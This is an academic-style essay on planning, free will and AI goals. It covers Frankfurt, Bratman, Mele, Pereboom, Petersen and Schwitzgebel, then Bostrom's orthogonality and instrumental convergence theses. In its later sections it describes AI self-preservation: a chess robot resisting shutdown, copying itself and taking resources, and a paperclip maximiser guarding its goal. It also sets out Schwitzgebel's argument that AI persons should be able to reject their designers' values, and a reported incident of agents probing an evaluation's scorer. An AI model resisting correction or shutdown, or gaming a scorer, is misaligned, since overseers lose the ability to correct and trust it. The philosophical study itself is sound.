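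The philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning explains what the wanton lacks. According to Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), an intention for the future is a commitment to act, with a role that belief and desire do not fill. People need such commitments because they have limited time to think and have to coordinate with other people and with their own later actions.

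Most plans are only partly worked out. Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to decide how to get to the airport. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he plans to meet a friend then, so he weighs the speed, convenience and cost of a taxi and a bus. His existing plans create the problem he has to solve and limit his options for solving it. They also have to be consistent with each other and with his beliefs, and he has to work out the means in time to carry out the plans.

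None of this would help if he kept reopening the question of whether to go home, so people tend not to reconsider their plans. Bratman gives the example of a person who has decided to go to the theatre and then finds that the tickets cost more than he expected. If he reconsidered, he might choose a concert instead. But reconsidering takes time and may disrupt other arrangements he has built around the first choice. When the time and disruption outweigh the gain from switching, it is reasonable for him to go to the play, even though he would have chosen the concert if he were starting afresh.

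People seldom calculate these costs. Bratman says they rely on habits that govern when they reconsider, and he judges a habit by how well it serves a person's rational desires in the long run. His own example is writing a book, because an author can justify sacrifices at the start only if he expects to keep going. If the historian's habits stop him from reopening the question nine times out of ten, his monthly chance of giving up falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, and his chance of finishing rises from 2 per cent to about 70 per cent.

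Such habits can also keep people in bad projects. Bratman answers that a person should reconsider a plan if it becomes obvious that dropping it would be better, even allowing for the trouble of reconsidering, unless he has reason to distrust his own judgment. Makowski adds that people often abandon intentions without reconsidering them, and argues that plans need "plasticity" as well as stability in unstable surroundings.

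### Could a wanton keep to a plan?

A wanton historian can keep writing his book on canals despite a stronger interest in lighthouses if he has a habit of not reconsidering his plans. Frankfurt says that a wanton pursues whatever course he is most strongly inclined to pursue, so the interest in lighthouses should win if the two projects compete. But the habit can take effect before they do. The historian sits down on Monday and opens the next box of canal records, and the question of lighthouses doesn't come up. He needs no opinion about his desires for this to happen, because his plan is about what to write, not about which desire should move him to write it.

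In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), Bratman lists three features that adult humans have beyond acting for a purpose: they reflect on their motives, make plans that organise their activity over time, and see themselves as agents who persist and complete long projects. Listing reflection and planning separately doesn't prove that a creature could plan without reflecting on its motives. But his account of habits does not seem to require such reflection, which suggests that stable plans can sustain a long project without second-order volitions.

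Bratman's 1992 argument, however, is mostly about changes in belief, such as the news about ticket prices, while the historian's problem is that his desires shift. For shifting preferences, Bratman appeals to how a person expects to look back on the plan. *What on Earth Was I Thinking?* (Hinchman, 2017) builds on this idea and describes forming an intention as projecting a future in which one will not ask the title's question with regret. The historian could expect to regret abandoning the canal. But if his wish to avoid regret is just another desire, it may lose to his interest in lighthouses, much as Watson said a second-order desire could lose, so a wanton would still have to rely mainly on habit.

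A clever wanton might also notice that his changing desires keep ruining his work. He could give away his books on lighthouses for the same reason he would close a window against the rain, without any view about what he ought to want. But he might also want his interest in canals to be the desire that moves him, because the book depends on it. This would be a second-order volition, since Frankfurt allows these to rest on any basis, even a capricious one, and the historian would no longer be a wanton. Long projects may therefore give intelligent agents a reason to form second-order volitions, just as they may give an agent a reason to protect a fixed goal.

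Even then, he would have chosen only a means, because he would want to stay interested in canals for the sake of the book and might never have asked whether the book was worth writing. Frankfurt's distinction between wantons and persons therefore differs from the distinction between agents that choose their final goals and agents that don't.

The difference shows if the historian permanently loses interest in canals in the second year. Whether he finishes the book then depends on how strong his habits are. Someone with values in Watson's sense can ask whether he is merely tired or has realised that the subject never deserved three years, and persistence doesn't answer that question. Bratman treats governing one's own life over time as a further topic in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017). He starts from the plans people already have and asks what such self-governance would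 involve.

### Planners that never ask why

Bratman's 1992 paper ends with a conjecture about AI, which he introduces through Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill but wouldn't kill you. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon you have no reason to drink. Because you can foresee this, it is hard to form the intention.

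Edward McClennen's version of the toxin puzzle adds a machine that tests whether you can carry out the plan. He thinks a "resolute" person would drink the toxin, because people who stick to such plans get the money. Bratman disagrees, arguing that a reflective agent wants a justification for each act as well as for her general habits, and when the afternoon comes she can see that drinking would only make her ill.

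The designer of an artificial planner does not have this problem. Bratman suggests that the designer can work out which strategies for reconsidering plans do best over the long run and build them in, and these might include going through with the drink. The machine need not be able to justify each step to itself. If Bratman is right, plans could be even more stable in a machine that never reflects on them than in a reasonable person. This design proposal does not rest on any experiment, but it describes something close to a wanton that can finish its projects.

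More recent writers on AI draw a similar distinction. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) separates intentional agency from reflective agency, which adds the ability to have desires about one's own desires. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, cites Frankfurt and makes self-reflection one of the conditions for an AI system to be a person. The system would have to evaluate itself and be able to change itself as a result. At the start of 2025, Ward knew of no work that tested AI systems for this and thought it unclear whether any existing system did it.

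Verschure's warning about relying on a system's own account of its choices applies here too, so evidence of a second-order volition would have to come from what the system did when two of its motives conflicted. Ward points out that AI agents are often assumed to have fixed goals, whereas a system that could examine its goals might change them. Stable plans alone would not give it a reason to change its goals.

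## Ernie, a person designed to perform one act

Frankfurt thought that a willing addict might be responsible for taking his drug even if someone else had deliberately made him an addict. Many people judge machines differently, saying that a machine cannot be free because engineers programmed its goals. This objection goes further than the claim that an AI agent borrows its subgoals from its users, since it would apply even to a machine that wanted things for itself.

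In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), the philosopher Alfred Mele describes a human being in a similar position. Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the state of the universe, so she can deduce how a zygote, or fertilised egg, will develop. She assembles one inside a woman called Mary, arranging its atoms so that the event will happen.

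The zygote grows into Ernie, a mentally healthy man with excellent self-control. Mele does not specify the act Ernie was designed to perform, but it could be lending his sister money for a boat. Thirty years later, Ernie thinks about the loan, judges that it is best to make it, and does so for that reason. He is well informed and nobody coerces him. If he has any values he could not give up, they play no part in his motivation.

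Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, sets out the argument that Mele builds on this story. In slightly simpler words, it runs:

1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not a free agent and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, Ernie's zygote does not differ significantly in origin from any normal human zygote in a deterministic universe.
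3. Therefore, determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

Mele does not accept the conclusion because he is undecided about the first premise. The second premise extends the problem to everyone else. If determinism is true, the state of the universe before any ordinary conception also guaranteed what the resulting person would do, and that person had no more say in it than Ernie did. Chance could even have produced Ernie's zygote without Diana, and the man who grew from it could have had the same childhood and lent the money after the same deliberation.

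### Four versions of Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion in stages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism*, other philosophers had already compared determinism to manipulation, but his four-case argument (2001) brought out the force of the comparison. In every case, Professor Plum kills White for his own advantage and passes the tests that compatibilists propose. The killing fits his character, he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him, and he would have held back if he had seen strong enough reasons to.

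1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum deliberates, which makes his reasoning more selfish.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and they have left him alone since.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way before he was old enough to resist.
4. Plum grew up normally in a deterministic world, and ordinary causes led him to reason this way.

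According to a guide by the technology-ethics institute IEET, the cases differ in how much manipulation they involve, and the first is the clearest example. Pereboom expects most people to say that Plum is not responsible in the first case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next is enough to make Plum responsible, so Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. Pereboom thinks the explanation in all four cases is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision.

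An AI system whose values come from training would fall somewhere between the second and third cases. Its developers decide in advance what tendencies they want, as the neuroscientists did. But they usually produce those tendencies through many examples and corrections, which is closer to how Plum's family trained him. If Pereboom is right that Plum is free in all four cases or in none, the system's exact place among them does not affect whether it is free. Anyone who says the system's training makes it unfree must also say that the ordinary Plum is unfree, or find a relevant difference between them.

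### Strawson and the impossibility of making oneself

Pereboom's four cases and Mele's story both assume determinism. Strawson's argument about ultimate responsibility, which came up earlier with the cup of tea, does not. Strawson, in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, puts it in general terms:

1. Nothing can be the cause of itself.
2. To be truly morally responsible for your actions, you would have to be the cause of yourself, at least in certain crucial mental respects.
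3. Therefore, nobody can be truly morally responsible for their actions.

People can change their characters, but only by drawing on traits they already have. A timid woman can make herself braver by practising public speaking every week, but she must already want to be braver and be persistent enough to keep practising. If she acquired those traits through some earlier effort, that effort also required traits she already had, and the endless series begins again. If an undetermined event in her brain made her persistent, she still did not make herself persistent.

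The philosopher Kristin Mickelson uses a related idea to argue that Mele's conclusion does not follow from his premises. Even if nobody in a deterministic universe is free, the reason may be constitutive luck rather than determinism. Constitutive luck is luck in the character and abilities one has, and people would depend on it in an undetermined universe too.

Strawson's second premise is open to challenge. In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman argues that common sense both supports and contradicts the idea that responsibility requires self-creation. For example, people may soften toward a cruel man when they learn about his childhood and still blame him for what he did last week. If Hartman is right, Strawson cannot assume that everyone accepts the requirement.

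His argument would in any case be little use to someone who wants to deny freedom only to machines. Neither an AI system nor the engineer who trained it created the values they each started with, so if this kind of freedom requires self-creation, both lack it.

### Is Ernie free after all?

Many compatibilists would reject Mele's first premise and say that Ernie is free. Fischer's defense of this reply starts with a case in which Ernie is conceived in the ordinary way. John and Mary use contraception, it fails, and they have a son called Ernie. Thirty years later, Ernie performs an act in a way that meets the usual compatibilist conditions. Fischer is inclined to say Ernie acts freely, and it would be strange to change that verdict after learning that the contraception had failed.

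Fischer then gradually changes the parents' intentions. They might have wanted a baby, or a baby with particular traits, or they might even have had sex at that exact moment because they believed it would lead their son to perform this act thirty years later. Fischer thinks none of this affects whether Ernie is responsible as an adult, in which case Diana's intentions should not affect it either.

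In another of Fischer's examples, Mary stays overnight at a reproductive centre where zygotes are scarce. A random-number generator picks her rather than another patient, and while she sleeps, a robot with no plans for the future implants the zygote that becomes Ernie. Fischer then replaces the robot with Diana, who wants Ernie to perform the act, and keeps everything else the same. He cannot see how this change makes the adult Ernie any less responsible.

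Michael McKenna gives Pereboom a similar answer, which he calls a hard-line reply. If a manipulated agent meets every condition of a good compatibilist theory, the compatibilist should accept that the agent can be free and responsible. McKenna begins with the ordinary Plum and works back to the Plum manipulated by neuroscientists. He does not claim to prove that the ordinary Plum is responsible. He thinks it is enough that nobody has shown otherwise. In that case, the lack of any relevant difference between the two cannot show that the manipulated Plum is not responsible.

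The reply is easier to accept for Ernie than for Plum in the first case, because Diana does nothing to Ernie after she makes the zygote, whereas the neuroscientists interfere with Plum as an adult, just as he is making up his mind. Fischer describes the result as a stalemate. People who begin with Diana will doubt that ordinary people are free if determinism is true, while people who begin with John and Mary will accept that Ernie is free.

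Even a stalemate undermines the objection from programmed goals. The objection requires that Diana's design takes away Ernie's freedom while ordinary causes leave everyone else's intact, and neither starting point supports that distinction. List argues that, if compatibilism is correct, deterministic hardware does not by itself rule out free will in people or AI systems, so a critic could not rely on software's determinism alone.

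### When personal history matters

Some compatibilists think freedom depends partly on how people came to have their values. In Mele's earlier example, Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers, but Ann works extremely hard and Beth cares about other things. Brainwashers secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's overnight. The next day, both women work late for the same reasons, but it is natural to say that only Ann does so freely, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to judge and change her values for herself.

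A theory of this kind need not deny that Ernie acts freely. He developed his values over an ordinary childhood, and nobody brainwashed him. Mele proposes conditions that compatibilists should treat as sufficient for acting freely, and he says that Ernie meets a version of them.

Robots may have more trouble qualifying as autonomous. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä apply Mele's account to robots and argue that a robot's history of being engineered would undermine its autonomy, even if it had every capacity that moral agency usually requires. But Beth already had values for the brainwashers to override, while a new robot has none until its engineers supply them. The comparison with Beth would fit much better if engineers retrained a working system to remove its existing values.

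"Instant agents" are imaginary beings that come into existence with adult minds, and philosophers disagree about whether they could be responsible for their first actions. If free will requires a personal history, an instant agent is not free at first, whether a designer or a freak accident produced it. It might become free later, after testing its values against experience. So a history requirement could exclude some machines from having free will, but for lacking a history rather than for being designed.

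A compatibilist could also agree that Ernie is not free but reject the second premise, so that ordinary people remain free. On this view, Ernie is not free because Diana intended the loan and made sure that it would happen. Oddly, this implies that if chance had assembled the same zygote and everything afterwards had gone the same way, the resulting man would be free, although neither he nor Ernie could find any difference in his own life or character.

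The view that only a designer's guarantee removes freedom would also rule out fewer machines than its supporters might hope. Developers can try to make a system helpful or honest, but they can't deduce everything it will do over the next thirty years, which is one reason they test it. On this view, a trained system that surprises its developers has a better claim to freedom than Ernie does.

### Training compared with upbringing

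Parents, like developers, try to instill particular values, so purpose alone does not separate upbringing from training. The more relevant differences concern what the child or the system can do in response. A girl whose parents teach her that the family must never sell its farm may come to doubt this while still living there. She can argue with them, visit friends whose families live differently, and leave. Her parents cannot restart her childhood to teach her differently, whereas developers who dislike what a system says about its values can often retrain it until it stops saying it.

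Timing also matters because a child becomes able to question her values while she is still forming them, whereas developers often fix most of a language model's tendencies before they deploy it and then leave the model itself unchanged. The model may criticize those tendencies well in one conversation, but the criticism will not affect the next one unless something stores it or the developers act on it.

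These differences can justify treating many current systems as less free than people, at least about their goals, but they do not separate all machines from all people. Developers could let a system revise its values over many years, and a strict sect could raise a child much as Plum's community raised him in the third case.

### People made to want to do laundry

The philosopher Steve Petersen argues that it might be permissible to design intelligent beings that want to serve human ends, a view he first defended in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007). In a later chapter, *Designing People to Serve*, he imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which can build a person from metal or biological molecules, with almost any built-in desires. One button produces a person who loves washing and folding laundry.

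Petersen's students often object that nothing so "programmed" could be a person. He replies that human beings would still be people if God had designed them. He adds that breeders selected Labrador retrievers to enjoy fetching, yet anyone who has spent time with one can see that the dog itself wants to fetch.

Petersen's argument about freedom compares two people who are identical down to their molecules. Natural selection might one day produce a person born with a much stronger love of mathematics than people have now. The Person-o-Matic could make an identical person today. If the evolved person is free and the manufactured one is not, their freedom depends entirely on how they came into existence. Petersen finds this hard to believe and suspects that people confuse designing someone with brainwashing someone who already has other desires.

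Petersen assumes that a person can reflect on a desire and reconsider it, as Gandhi did when he refused food. If the laundry-lover reasoned her way out of loving laundry, he says, it would be wrong to make her continue. He admits that such a change might be about as unlikely as a human reasoning herself out of eating and sex. He also admits that he sometimes still feels something is "ethically fishy" about these cases, though he does not give that feeling much weight without a better argument.

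Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, think an agent's history matters more than Petersen allows. They imagine Sun Probe, a conscious AI that plunges into the Sun on a three-day scientific mission. It has wanted to do this since its first thought, and it believes the choice is free. Second Probe has the same values and makes the same plunge, but grew up with robot parents, went to school and eventually chose to study the Sun. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that Second Probe owns its choice more fully because it had time to consider other values.

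The two probes could do equally good science. Both have to obtain the most valuable information they can, which means judging what is valuable and adjusting their instruments as their theories change. Sun Probe can do all this without ever having had the chance to choose a different life. It lacks self-directed choice about the mission, and it would lack this just as much if an accident had given it the same fixed desire.

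Schwitzgebel and Garza's butler robot, Robo-Jeeves, has a different problem, because it wants whatever its owner wants. If the owner irrationally prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, the robot's preferences must be circular too. The laundry-lover's desire is at least her own in that it does not change whenever her employer's desires do.

In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) objects to what such beings are like, however they came to exist. His example is Klara, the devoted robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. She is happy, but she does not value herself as the equal of the girl she serves. Schwitzgebel contrasts her with Cam, a university graduate who has spent decades cleaning up a student cafeteria because the work suits him. A robot that chose a similar life for similar reasons would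 quit if the conditions became bad enough, and it would not hand over its motorcycle just because a human wanted it.

Schwitzgebel concludes that if an AI has the moral standing of a person, its designers should not make it unconditionally safe for humans or aligned with their goals. It should be able to reject its designers' values and resist oppression. He recognises that a powerful AI with its own goals could be very dangerous, and one solution he offers is to avoid creating AI persons at all. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) also opposes designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants, arguing that this violates their autonomy.

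Petersen asks who the design could harm, since the laundry-lover would not have existed without it. Schwitzgebel answers with the case of parents who agree to have a child only because they plan to kill it painlessly at age nine. The child might prefer nine happy years to none, but the parents still act wrongly. This is a good reply about the ethics of creating someone, but it does not show that the person created lacks free will.

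The two philosophers disagree less about freedom than they first appear to. Both think a person should be able to reject the values a designer supplied, but Schwitzgebel also wants AI persons to have a tendency to reconsider those values, because they might never use the ability otherwise. Klara's manufacturers could have built that tendency into her, and she would still have been just as much a product of design.

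## The paperclip maximiser, an unlimited goal that was never chosen

Petersen thought his laundry-lover might, however improbably, reason her way out of loving laundry. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines machines that would have no reason to try. One machine's only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Another calculates the digits of pi forever, and a third makes as many paperclips as it can. The paperclip machine has become the standard example. In the usual story, its designers give it the goal, it grows far more intelligent than any human, and it turns the whole world into paperclips, people included. It never chose this goal, and no number of paperclips would complete it.

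### Any goal with any level of intelligence

Bostrom calls the general claim behind these examples the orthogonality thesis. It holds that nearly any level of intelligence could, in principle, be combined with nearly any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and if intelligence and final goals were the two axes of a graph, almost every point would represent a possible agent. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to become less intelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

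He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to what Legg and Hutter measure. On this definition, the thesis can look almost trivial, since software that finds the cheapest way to deliver wire to a paperclip factory could do the same for bandages going to a hospital. It is harder to say whether a very intelligent machine would learn something that changed its goals.

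David Hume's theory of motivation suggests that it would not. For Hume, reason shows people how to get what they already want but does not set their ends, because a belief alone cannot move anyone to act. Suppose the machine works out that its next factory will poison a river. On Hume's view, this discovery affects what the machine does only if the poison would frustrate a desire it already has, such as a desire for the people downstream to be well. If it wants only paperclips, it will change its plans only if the poison would interfere with making them.

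Bostrom draws support from Hume but says the thesis could hold without Hume's view. Even if some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves, a strong enough desire for paperclips might override them. A machine might also become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs, or have a mind so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

Some philosophers think certain desires are irrational however well a person pursues them. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Bostrom takes no position on whether this is irrational. He points out that the man could still be an excellent planner, and the orthogonality thesis is about that skill. This makes the thesis easier to defend but narrower, since it leaves open whether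 a fully rational agent could want only paperclips.

### Why different goals lead to similar subgoals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that even a robot whose only purpose is chess could be dangerous. Unless its designers were very careful, it would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. It would do this without any malice or fear of death, because it can't win games once it is switched off and can win more of them with more computing power. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, which he defines in *The basic AI drives* (2008) as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

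Bostrom calls his version the instrumental convergence thesis. Some subgoals help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. The machine that calculates pi and the machine that counts sand have different final goals, but both need electricity, and both get more done if nobody dismantles them.

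A goal with a clear end point can have the same effect. In a footnote, Bostrom considers a machine whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. Suppose that the first check raises its confidence from 99 to 99.9 per cent and the next to 99.99 per cent. Each check adds less confidence than the one before, but the machine will keep checking if doing so has no downside and no other action has a higher expected value. Whether a task ever ends therefore depends partly on whether the agent can stop when it is almost certain that the task is done.

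Bostrom allows that some agents will have little use for more intelligence or resources. An agent with reliable expert advisers may need little intelligence of its own. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent that lacks the technology to use extra resources may gain too little from them to justify acquiring them. A more basic difficulty, raised in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, is that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. A natural answer is that a subgoal promotes a final goal by making it more likely to be achieved, but philosophers have proposed others.

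### A million paperclips or a thousand

Keeping one's present final goal is the most important of these subgoals here, because it would stop the machine from ever choosing a different one. Suppose the paperclip machine considers switching to staples. If it keeps its goal, it expects to make 1,000,000 paperclips. If it switches, it will finish the current batch of 1,000 paperclips and then make only staples.

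| | Expected paperclips | Expected staples |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Switch to the staple goal | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The machine judges the options by its present goal, which counts only paperclips, so keeping that goal comes out ahead by 999,000 paperclips. A machine whose goal was already to make staples would prefer the second row, given the same predictions, but the paperclip machine does not have that goal when it decides. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), gives the same reasoning for a machine that considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead.

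The machine predicts how many paperclips each option would produce and compares the totals. It never considers whether paperclips are worth making. If it discovered that it was wrong about the supply of wire, it would revise its prediction. But it couldn't learn from any fact about wire that its goal was a mistake, because it judges results only by the number of paperclips. Frankfurt's wanton also never asks whether his desires are worth having, but he has several of them, and a new one can draw him away from his project.

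The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see that ecosystems matter more than office supplies. Häggström answered that a machine that gave up making paperclips for that reason would never have had the goal of maximising them. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He later acknowledged that this answer is slightly circular. It assumes that a final goal can be fixed in this way, which is part of what he was defending.

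Even a committed paperclip maximiser would change its goal in some circumstances. Häggström imagines that a more powerful machine captures it and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. Obeying would lead to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its own goal. In one of Bostrom's less dramatic examples, an agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, because nobody would make deals with it otherwise.

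The captured machine chooses which goal to have, so in a literal sense its choice is self-directed. But it never questions the final goal it gives up. It adopts the new one only as a means to more paperclips, much as the canal historian might want to stay interested in canals for the sake of his book.

### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. A woman who wants to go to Lisbon but never buys a ticket fails to take the means to her end. If she doesn't buy one because she no longer wants to go, she has not failed in this way. Likewise, a machine that drops its paperclip goal is not failing to pursue that goal, because it no longer has it.

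This is a good objection to the claim that any rational agent must protect its goals. It is less effective against the machine in the table, which ranks whole futures by the paperclips they contain. A critic of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* finds it plausible that AI systems will have preferences of roughly this form:

value of a plan = E[Σ V₀(s_t)], summed over all future times t

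Here, s_t is the state of the world at time t, V₀ is how much the agent values such a state now, and E is the expected value, which the agent uses because it is uncertain what will happen. The subscript zero means that the agent judges every moment by its present values, so it has a reason to stop its future self from wanting staples. If it judged each moment by whatever goal it would have by then, it could rate the second row of the table as highly as the first. Whether a machine protects its goal therefore depends on whether it judges the future by its present goal or by its later ones, and intelligence alone doesn't determine that.

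### The Kantian objection

Kantians think the paperclip calculation overlooks that a rational agent can always step back from an aim and ask whether there is good reason to have it. "Because it is my aim" does not answer that question. Kant described autonomy as giving oneself the law, which Totschnig, in *Fully autonomous AI*, contrasts with the weaker sense in which engineers call a self-driving car autonomous. A fully autonomous machine would decide for itself what to work for, such as knowledge or justice. Totschnig argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world and of itself may well change its final goal as it develops. He claims only that such a machine is possible, not that anyone could build it today.

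Müller and Cannon (2021) similarly argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that a person whose parents raised her to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up.

She could, but she would have other feelings and desires to draw on. Counting sand might bore her, and she might envy friends who do other things or want time for a family. Müller and Cannon themselves observe that people often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another. A machine with a single final goal has no such conflict. It can consider whether to make paperclips, but its only standard for deciding is the number of paperclips.

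A Kantian can reply that reason supplies its own standard, such as whether everyone could act on the same principle. "Turn everyone else into paperclips" would surely fail that test, and a superintelligent machine could work this out. But it might know this without being motivated to act on it. Kant held that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motivation to act on it, and Hume denied this. Bostrom does not need to settle the disagreement. He says that even if moral facts would motivate any fully rational agent, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them fully. His reply succeeds, but anyone who uses it has to give up the claim that the maximiser is rational in every respect.

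### One argument, two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon's main complaint concerns the use that people make of the orthogonality thesis. They reconstruct the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity roughly as follows:

1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
2. An agent with any level of intelligence can have any goal.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI puts humanity's existence at risk.

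They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them, in which case the conclusion does not follow. The first premise is about general intelligence, the kind humans have, but much more of it. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal.

An existing chess program can beat every human player and still threaten nobody, because it models nothing beyond the board. To become Omohundro's dangerous robot, it would have to realise that its games depend on electricity and that people might cut off the supply. Müller and Cannon call this moving to a wider frame, and they ask why a system that can widen its frame that far would stop short of asking whether winning matters. They imagine AlphaGo+++, a much improved version of a program that plays Go. Under the argument for existential risk, it can think "I cannot win at Go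 if I am turned off" but apparently not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", a limit that Müller and Cannon find arbitrary.

Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, since everything the dangerous machine works out serves its goal. The program can consider the thought that some things matter more than Go, but it won't accept it, because the thought is false by the program's own measure. Greater intelligence makes false claims harder to believe, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

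That reply depends heavily on the phrase "by its own measure". Müller and Cannon presumably mean that some things are more important whatever the program's goal is. Häggström therefore also considers claims whose meaning does not depend on the program's goal, such as the claim that killing everyone would break more of the Ten Commandments. The program could accept this claim as true without changing what it does.

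Häggström argues that the objection works only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels it to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it holds, but admits that most of his reasoning about the paperclip machine would fail if it did. Even then people might not be safe, because the true morality might favour replacing them with something else. Bostrom has discussed the possibility that the true morality would require turning matter into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure, and human brains are unlikely to be that arrangement.

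One of Müller and Cannon's comparisons supports Häggström's position. They contrast a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep redefining the problem as the battle changes and may abandon one battle to win the war. The general thinks much more broadly than the soldier, but she is still trying to win the war. Asking whether the war was worth fighting is a further step. Looking for means within a wider frame is therefore different in principle from questioning the end, and a machine might be able to do the first without ever doing the second. But Müller and Cannon are right that this claim needs an argument when the machine has every human ability, and the physicist David Deutsch thinks that a general intelligence must be free to reject its goals.

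### What could exist and what people are likely to build

The orthogonality thesis describes which agents are possible, not which ones people will build. Bostrom notes that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal. Yet he writes that a machine that values only the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. This is an engineering claim, which needs support beyond the thesis itself.

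*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that defenders of the thesis slide from the first kind of claim to the second and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. The criticism is fair when someone treats the possibility of a paperclip maximiser as evidence that one will be built.

Bostrom's claim about pi is plausible if engineers write a machine's goal as a formula, because "more digits" is much easier to write down than "human welfare". But a language model's tendencies come from training, and they need not be simple or exactly what its developers intended. This makes a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips seem less likely, though the goals that emerge may not be good.

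Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with the idea of treating an AI's changing goals as a path through the space of possible goals. The path could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only at the one true morality if the Moral Realism Tall Order holds. There may also be a middle position, in which the path can settle at a limited number of points and developers would need to start the system close to a good one.

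### Do trained models have stable preferences?

The argument about goal preservation applies to existing AI systems only to the extent that they have stable preferences. A model with such preferences would rank outcomes in the same order when someone reworded the question, and would keep that ranking from one task to the next. It would also act on the ranking even when that meant giving something up.

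We can't tell from theory alone whether to expect this. Omohundro thinks that intelligent systems will tend to make their preferences consistent, because inconsistency is wasteful. Someone with circular preferences, like Robo-Jeeves's owner, could keep switching forever and never be better off. Bostrom is more cautious, because an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies may lose little by keeping them, and it saves the effort of removing them.

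The evidence about present systems is suggestive at best. The critic who proposed the formula with V₀ thinks that current AIs "seem to be a bit like that", but this is only an impression, and a model may answer the same question differently when the prompt changes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. This suggests that they strongly pursued a subgoal, since knowledge of the scorer was useful for getting a passing score. But the incident involved one kind of task over a few days, and an agent can be very persistent within a task without having any preference that outlasts it.

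### What an unlimited goal requires

A stamping press can make paperclips for as long as someone feeds it wire, but it has no goal. To pursue paperclips as an unlimited goal, a system needs agency and enough intelligence to compare plans and deal with obstacles. The goal does not become harder to understand as the number of paperclips grows, because 1,000,001 is more than 1,000,000 in the same way that 2 is more than 1.

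However, the system has to count the right thing. If the goal of Omohundro's chess robot were to raise the number in its register of games won, it could just change the number, like Legg and Hutter's agent with control over its own rewards. A paperclip machine with the same flaw would leave its wire unused and add zeros to its counter, so its goal would still be unlimited but would no longer be about paperclips.

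"Paperclip" also needs a definite meaning. Suppose the machine learns to make clips from a few hundred atoms, far too small to hold paper. If its goal specifies whether these count, it can carry on as before. If not, the goal is underspecified as well as unlimited, and the machine has to decide what it is trying to make. Bostrom mentions a related case in which an agent's basic picture of the world changes and the agent has to translate its goal into the new terms.

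None of this requires self-directed choice, because the machine does not have to choose paperclips as its goal, approve of them or be able to give them up. It might still have free will on List's test, since it chooses among many possible means and its goal would explain a very wide range of its actions. With a goal of this kind, being able to question whether paperclips are worth making would only add another way the machine might stop.

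## Voyager and other agents that set their own tasks

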